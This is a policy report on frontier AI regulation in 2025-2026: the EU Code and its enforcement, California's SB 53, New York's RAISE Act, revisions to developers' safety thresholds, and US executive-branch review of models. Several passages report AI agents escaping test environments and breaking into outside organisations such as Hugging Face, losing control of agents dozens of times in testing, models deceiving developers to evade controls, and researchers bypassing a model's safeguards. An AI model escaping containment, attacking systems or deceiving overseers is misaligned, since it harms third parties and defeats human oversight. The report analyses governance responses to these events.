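Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Google signed after earlier casting doubt on whether it would take part. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and said it would not sign without significant changes, but it still refused after getting some of those changes.

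Other participants' views diverged. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out. An industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed several improvements but found parts of the text overly complex and inflexible. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that, by publication, most industry groups were calling the Code too restrictive, while campaigners and safety advocates thought its drafters had deferred too much to the companies. Open debate produced a text that most large developers would sign, but it did not reconcile the two sides.

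The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Shortly before the powers took effect, a Commission official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early, and one organiser expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

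The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office about compliance, so companies already in those private talks did not receive it.

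The Commission did not publish the names of the companies that received the safety requests, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests went to those two companies after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

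The EU held its public debate before settling the rules, and now applies them largely through confidential exchanges with developers. Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and EU law protects the business secrets in it. The office can also request information and follow the request with a fine.

### California's second attempt

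California's legislature passed a stricter bill than the Code, the governor vetoed it, and the legislature then passed a milder one. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have been barred from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and certain kinds of damage costing at least $500 million. They would also have needed to be able to shut the model down.

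The public fight was bitter. The bill's criminal penalties were for lying to the state, but some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. In August, Wiener removed the criminal penalties and a proposed new regulator. He also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

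Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He said this might give the public a false sense of security. He turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments for three weeks and issued the final version in June. They described training computation as a useful first filter that worked best alongside other measures.

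Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around the report's emphasis on transparency, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law relies mainly on developers to publish their own safety rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) trace its approach to the expert report and credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They are not disinterested, since Cuéllar is one of them. The European and Californian cases are also not fully independent, because Rishi Bommasani, one of the thirteen experts behind the EU Code, was a lead writer of the Californian report.

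SB 53 kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's complaint about judging models by size, and added heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law uses these numbers only to define who is covered and what counts as a catastrophe. It omits the earlier bill's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, and legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits shortly before passing it.

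Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, responded fairly warmly to SB 53 after Newsom signed it. The bill had changed much more than the companies' positions had, so their response is weak evidence that the year of debate softened them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of SB 1047, hardened its position. In August 2025, it helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws.

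### Posturing and vague text

Critics of open debate expect the parties to perform for their own supporters and then settle on wording that commits them to little. The EU Code appears to support this view. Companies denounced the second draft, and the third no longer included the common scale for risk tiers.

But publicity probably doesn't explain that change. If the companies had been posturing, they would likely have sounded more flexible in private. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the confidential papers that Google and Microsoft gave to member states echoed what Meta was saying publicly. This is limited evidence against posturing, since lobbying papers are also written to persuade. The timing doesn't fit either, because the first draft was vague before most of the arguing had begun, and the unacceptable tier disappeared after the public rounds had ended. OpenAI's Critical threshold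 is also vague, though no public negotiation shaped it.

The companies' freedom not to sign is a better explanation. A campaigner told the investigators that if developers didn't sign, the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources", so the drafters had to offer them enough to make them sign. Developers would have the same leverage in confidential talks, and nobody outside would see what they had obtained with it.

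The objection is stronger in California. The public fight over SB 1047 rewarded exaggeration and ended without a law, and agreement on SB 53 came only after a small group of experts reframed the problem. But that group published its draft and took comments before finishing, so its success doesn't support secrecy. SB 53 is also fairly precise about what it covers, and its weakness is that it requires less than SB 1047 would have.

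Both debates settled some parts of a threshold, but neither set the level of capability at which a developer has to stop. The EU Code names hazards, requires measurable tiers and forbids developers to proceed when they find the risk unacceptable. SB 53 quantifies the harm. A private agreement would improve on them only if it set that capability level.

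## The case for publication first

The European and Californian debates left developers to choose their own stopping points, so most thresholds now in use were written and published by individual companies. Supporters of disclosing first consider this a sensible start. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative American think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Publication should produce evidence in the meantime, while developers, who have much of the technical expertise, continue to choose the safeguards.

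The main argument is that a published threshold binds its author. If a developer breaks a private agreement, the officials who made it may be the only outsiders able to notice. Rivals, journalists and campaigners can compare a new model with a published threshold, and can also find mistakes in the threshold itself. Zinner could compare Anthropic's two answers about its AI research threshold only because the threshold and both answers were available to read. A regulator can also object to a particular sentence in a published text instead of asking a company in general terms whether it is being careful.

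### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's SB 53, which legislators passed after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, made publication a legal duty from the start of 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) doesn't specify where any threshold should be, but it requires the framework to describe how the developer defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests models against them, applies protections based on the results and uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

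A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

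Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers of any size must tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports. The public will get an anonymized annual summary starting in January 2027, so there are no official figures yet for the law's first year.

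The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This is the strongest way that publication binds a developer in California, because it lets a court enforce the company's own document.

### The law's first year

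The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Those definitions had been public for more than nine months before the attack. Publishing a threshold lets people look for gaps in it, but someone with authority still has to close them.

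Outsiders had more success with a company's document. In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework that the law required, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

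OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had made prominent. The group could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published its promise. If the group is right, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, which is 0.6% of the revenue at which the law classes a developer as "large".

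California sued OpenAI on November 16, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state could therefore sue over OpenAI's public assurances, and it might have been able to do so without SB 53.

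The complaint also shows how much a developer can leave unpublished. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

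Ziosi and colleagues, writing a few days before the lawsuit, judged SB 53 a critical first step. They also wanted California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several of them have an interest in the outcome. Since working on the report, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, another writer has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI.

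Eight days after their report, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) went further, recommending that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Legislators would have to turn these proposals into law.

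Supporters of disclosure-first could say their method worked as planned, since California learned from a light law and then proposed a heavier one. But the governor's office justified the change mainly by citing the recent breakouts, and SB 53's reporting rules had missed the best known of them. Hugging Face discovered that attack and, by the state's account, had to tell OpenAI about it.

### New York's version

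New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act copies California's framework requirements and definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers will have to publish a report before or at the time of each release.

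The amendment also cut the act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for later ones (previously $30 million), according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The heaviest duties now apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, the threshold California uses.

New York remains stricter in some ways. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. The rule-making power may matter more than the deadline, because the office might be able to demand more detail about thresholds without a new law.

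New York's legislature had originally required independent audits as well. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that this requirement disappeared during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires leading developers to undergo an annual outside audit of whether they have followed their own published frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification.

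### What happened when developers revised their thresholds

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework but lets it write a new one. How much publication constrains companies therefore depends on how they revise their frameworks. The main changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic went in different directions.

| Developer and date | Subject | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
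| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical cyber capability | Kept, in nearly the same words as in 2023 | None needed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion | Dropped | Usage rules and other policies would deal with it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Moved to a research list without thresholds | Full study needs classified information |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Added | Models might change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
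| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | Replaced with company plans and industry recommendations | Pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Doubling the rate of AI progress | Clarified | The old wording had two possible meanings |

Anthropic's February revision is the clearest evidence against the binding argument. The promise to pause had been central to its policy since 2023, and the company had repeated it publicly and won praise for it. Anthropic replaced it weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law required only that the company publish the new text with a justification. The April clarification was a smaller change, but it probably loosened the threshold too. Anthropic rejected the reading that the threshold meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, which a company would usually reach before the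 threshold Anthropic chose.

Timing also matters, because a developer that revises its rules just before a release knows roughly which ones will be hard to meet for the new model. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is the best evidence for publishing first. The company wrote the threshold in 2023, kept it when rewriting much of the surrounding document in 2025, and paused work on Astra when the model came close to it in 2026. OpenAI might have paused anyway after the attack on Hugging Face, but because the threshold was public, the company could hardly have raised it that August without people noticing.

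OpenAI's treatment of persuasion as a risk category suggests that outside rules bind a company more firmly than its own earlier policies do. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a similar one five months later. OpenAI then brought harmful manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators in California and Europe. The framework's four categories match the compulsory list in the EU Code. Critics had been able to object to the original omission because the policy was public, but OpenAI restored the category only once it had regulators to satisfy.

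### The 50% standard for COVID-19 vaccines

In drug regulation, a threshold can be set by a regulator rather than by the companies that make the product. On June 30, 2020, before any company had results from a large trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its standard for COVID-19 vaccines. The guidance took effect immediately and required a vaccine to be at least 50% effective in a trial against a placebo (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine guidance, setting 50% effectiveness threshold*). The adjusted lower bound on the effectiveness estimate also had to be above 30% (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*).

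Efficacy is the share of illness that a vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (risk of illness with the vaccine ÷ risk of illness with the placebo)

Suppose a trial gives 15,000 people the vaccine and 15,000 the placebo, and 60 people in the vaccine group fall ill compared with 120 in the placebo group. The point estimate, or single best estimate, of the vaccine's efficacy is 1 − 60/120 = 50%.

Luck affects that estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of efficacies reasonably compatible with the results. For 60 cases against 120, it runs from about 32% to 63%, so the vaccine passes because the lower bound is above 30%. If the trial had stopped with 10 cases against 20, the point estimate would still have been 50%, but the interval would have run from about −7% to 77%. The vaccine would have failed, since it might have had no effect. A vaccine with a point estimate of exactly 50% needs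 a little over 150 cases across the two groups to pass. The word "adjusted" means the interval must be wider if the company checks its results partway through, since each check is another chance for a lucky result.

The first number therefore sets how good a vaccine must be, and the second sets how sure the regulator must be. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent of the second number, so the company could take 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical capability to declaring that Astra had it.

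The FDA wanted to avoid wasting resources on a vaccine of limited value and to win enough public confidence for people to accept a good one, according to Citeline's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. Peter Marks, the agency's head of vaccines, argued in FDAnews' *FDA Outlines Required COVID-19 Vaccine Data in New Guidance* that openness about its scientific thinking would help build that confidence. Outsiders could judge the 50% threshold at once, and Heidt found experts divided over whether it was too low or too demanding in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*. Outsiders could also compare it with the World Health Organization's benchmarks, which BioSpace's *FDA Sets Bar for COVID-19 Vaccine Approval at 50% Effectiveness* gives as 70% efficacy lasting a year at the high end and 50% lasting six months at the low end.

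In the end, the 50% efficacy threshold faced little pressure. In the trial of Pfizer's vaccine, the first that the FDA authorised, there were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%. The political fight was over safety. The June guidance called for three to four weeks of follow-up for adverse events (Fox, 2020, *Coronavirus vaccines need to have 50% efficacy or better*). In September, the FDA drafted a stricter condition for emergency authorisation, requiring at least half of a trial's participants to be observed for two months after their final dose. This condition would almost certainly delay any authorisation until after the presidential election on November 3.

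The FDA sent the draft to the White House, where officials held it back, the New York Times reported on October 5. But the agency's outside vaccine advisers were due to meet on October 22, and the agency publishes briefing papers for such meetings. The FDA (2020) released its paper on October 6. In it, the agency included the two-month condition and committed itself to "as much transparency as possible to the American public" within confidentiality rules. The White House cleared the full guidance the same day, and President Trump called the new rules a "political hit job".

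Publication probably protected the condition, since the White House would have had to overrule the FDA in public a month before an election. It also helped that the agency had already told manufacturers privately what it expected, and that nine of them had publicly pledged in September to wait for adequate evidence. Meeting the condition also delayed Pfizer only briefly. The company announced its first efficacy results on November 9 and applied for authorisation on November 20, once it had the safety data.

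The FDA later dropped the 50% figure too, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*, and its updated guidance asked companies to justify their efficacy estimates appropriately instead. But the figure stayed in place for the period the agency had written it for. The FDA set it with no vaccine to sell and without knowing how the trials would turn out, and it could refuse any product that fell short. A developer that publishes its own threshold has a product to sell, often knows how its next model is performing, and decides for itself whether the model has passed.

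### Thresholds that are easy to meet

Those differences raise the objection that developers will publish only thresholds they can easily meet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The penalties may even encourage weak promises, because a developer that promises less is less likely to break its commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should bar developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and let agencies set and enforce minimum safety measures.

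Published thresholds can constrain developers, so the objection goes too far if it means they never do. OpenAI's Critical threshold delayed its largest planned training run. But the company had written that threshold more than two years earlier, when such a model seemed distant, and it is easier to promise restraint that won't be needed soon. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause as its models became more capable. Publication lets readers see and criticize a weak threshold, but the developer may ignore them. Audits like those in Illinois don't solve this problem, because a company can fully comply with an undemanding framework.

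California's proposed baseline standards would solve the problem in principle, because the state would set the thresholds instead of the companies. But the state would need evidence to set them, and much of it is available only from developers or in test results that they share confidentially with CAISI.

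## How the United States negotiated its 2026 review framework

The US government began work on its own AI threshold because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace, and limited access to a group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Before the announcement, the Trump administration had largely left AI developers alone. By the end of June, it had issued an executive order on early access to such models, driven two newer Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

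The order is public, but most of what outsiders know about the bargaining around it comes from company statements, unnamed officials and letters that reporters have seen.

| Date (2026) | Issue | Government's position | Developers' position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to May | Length of early access | Up to 90 days | Some wanted about 14 days | The draft order kept 90 days |
| May 21 | Signing the order | Agencies had a text ready, but Trump disliked parts of it | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour, others reportedly against | Trump postponed the signing |
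| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Officials needed early access for security | Several large companies backed a shorter window | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| June 12 to 30 | Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic must get a licence | The reported flaw was minor | Both models went offline, then returned after Anthropic added a safeguard |
| June 25 to July 9 | Release of GPT-5.6 | Start with approved partners | OpenAI wanted an open launch | About 20 companies got it first, and the public 13 days later |
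| August 1 to 4 | The review framework | Finished, but not for publication | Accounts differ on whether companies had seen a draft | Still unpublished on October 13 |
| September 29 | White House accord | Companies should police themselves | Six companies signed | Controls and audits without legal force |
| December 3 | Carrying out the accord | Set dates | Agreed to the dates | Auditors by December 31, minimum standards by January 31 |

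### The argument over 90 days

Talks were under way by late April. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated June 30, describes ten weeks of work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies on the approach behind the order. According to Fortune (2026), officials also spent weeks negotiating the order's wording among themselves and briefed leading companies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they favoured a voluntary system of government testing.

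The main dispute was over how long the government would have access to a model before launch. Gold and Holmes report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one version of the order would have allowed up to 90 days, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. A longer window gives officials more time to find and fix weaknesses in banks, hospitals and government networks before attackers can use the model, but it also delays the developers that cooperate. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, thought the security benefit justified the delay, though they accepted that a participating company would release its model later than one that stayed out.

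They also relayed a practical objection from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model stayed under review for the full window, the government would have about six models to examine at any one time with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window, and about one with a 14-day window. Not every model would qualify for review, but a 90-day window would still have given testers three times the load of a 30-day window.

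*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said companies were also unsure whether they could share a model with allied governments during the US window. The same source questioned why the Treasury had a leading role in fixing software flaws, which is usually work for NIST and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

### The signing on May 21

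The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign the order on Thursday, May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and feared it would weaken America's lead over China.

Accounts of who changed Trump's mind conflict, and Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* summarises two of them. Politico reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the president that morning without warning White House staff. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before he had begun to worry that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also made calls that helped persuade Trump. Semafor also named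 all three men and reported that their argument appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

Musk called the Post's account false and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios placed both conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which doesn't settle whether they came before the decision. The evidence for Sacks' role is stronger, because all these accounts include him. Trump may also have needed little persuading, since one source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". Another, more trivial explanation, which Politico offered and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeats, is that some chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies.

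After weeks of consultation, two of the most affected companies supported the text, but it had not won over the president or the people he listened to. Five days later, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that opponents of the order had undermined their own aims. Without a settled process, they wrote, the government would still seek access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They expected that when a real threat arrived, a White House under pressure would overreach.

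WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the order's quick revival to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, working with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that their models were becoming more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Trump approved a revised version on the night of June 1, once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and signed it the next day.

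The government came down from 90 days to 30, much closer to the companies' opening position of 14. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the change as a likely compromise within the government, between officials worried about cyberattacks and officials who shared the industry's fear of regulation. WIRED's account supports this reading, since the decisive meeting was among officials, with Sacks dialled in. The companies mattered mainly because each faction could cite some of them.

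### What Executive Order 14409 says

Apart from the window, the signed order is nearly identical to the draft Trump had rejected. Much of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own defences, including a Treasury-led clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Section 3 deals with new AI models.

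That section gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to do two jobs. The first was to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination, but must first consult Cairncross and the president's science adviser, along with the head of CISA and other War Department officials as appropriate.

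The wording leaves some doubt about who applies the threshold to a particular model. Developers may ask "the Federal Government" whether a model under development qualifies, and the most natural reading is that the NSA director decides this too. Developers have no say in either decision, though officials can share assessments with them "as appropriate". The lead departments must consult Commerce about the programme as a whole. The NSA director doesn't have to consult it about the threshold, even though Commerce's testing body, CAISI, has worked with developers the longest.

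The second job was to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and help the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. Under the order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to these partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, although WIRED describes the window as the 30 days before public release.

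The order makes public one of a threshold's four parts, the hazard, and classifies the measure and the level. The fourth part, the action, is limited to early access. A developer whose model crosses the threshold doesn't have to add a safeguard or delay its launch beyond the period it has agreed to. The negotiations covered early access, especially how long it lasts, but not the level. The order leaves the level, the central number in the American system, to the NSA director, so developers did not agree to it.

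Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The same clause was in the May draft and had failed to reassure Sacks. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments, and adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A department with its own legal power over a model could therefore still use that power, and Commerce did so ten days later.

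### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards and went to the public. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

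At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

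Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The administration believed that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

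Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

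The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce often sends chip companies private "is-informed" letters telling them that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found that no earlier letter had been so broad. Export control experts told Reuters that people use AI models over the internet, and that the export rules don't cover this kind of remote access.

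Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government had put it on a national security blacklist, and Anthropic was suing the Pentagon. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that on June 22 OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model whose abilities rivalled those of Mythos, and met far less political resistance. Three days later, news broke that the government had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which made the suspicion less plausible.

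During the negotiations, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, Lutnick held regular calls with the company, and Cairncross joined a meeting at Commerce on June 15. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

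The controls ended on June 30. In his letter that day, Lutnick said Anthropic had pledged to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. When he announced the decision on X, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

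Anthropic's most concrete concession was a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding work. The company published four further commitments:

- to give government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
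- to work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

These terms fit the stated reason for the controls only loosely. A classifier limits what Chinese or Russian intelligence officers can do with an account, but doesn't keep them from opening one. It limits American criminals in the same way, although Lutnick's letter had not restricted Americans' access. In this first serious dispute after Executive Order 14409, the two sides in practice bargained over how strong the safeguards had to be. The order had no rule that could settle this, because its threshold concerns only what a model can do, not the protections around it.

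Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when a bypass should prompt them to act, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Commerce might have scored it differently, but with a shared standard both sides would at least have known where they disagreed.

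### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI had reason to expect an easier time because it had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer.

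Cairncross's office and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said officials asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure it had adequate safeguards. Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24 because he wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. That was a sensible precaution if the government really had approved Fable 5 before Lutnick acted against it.

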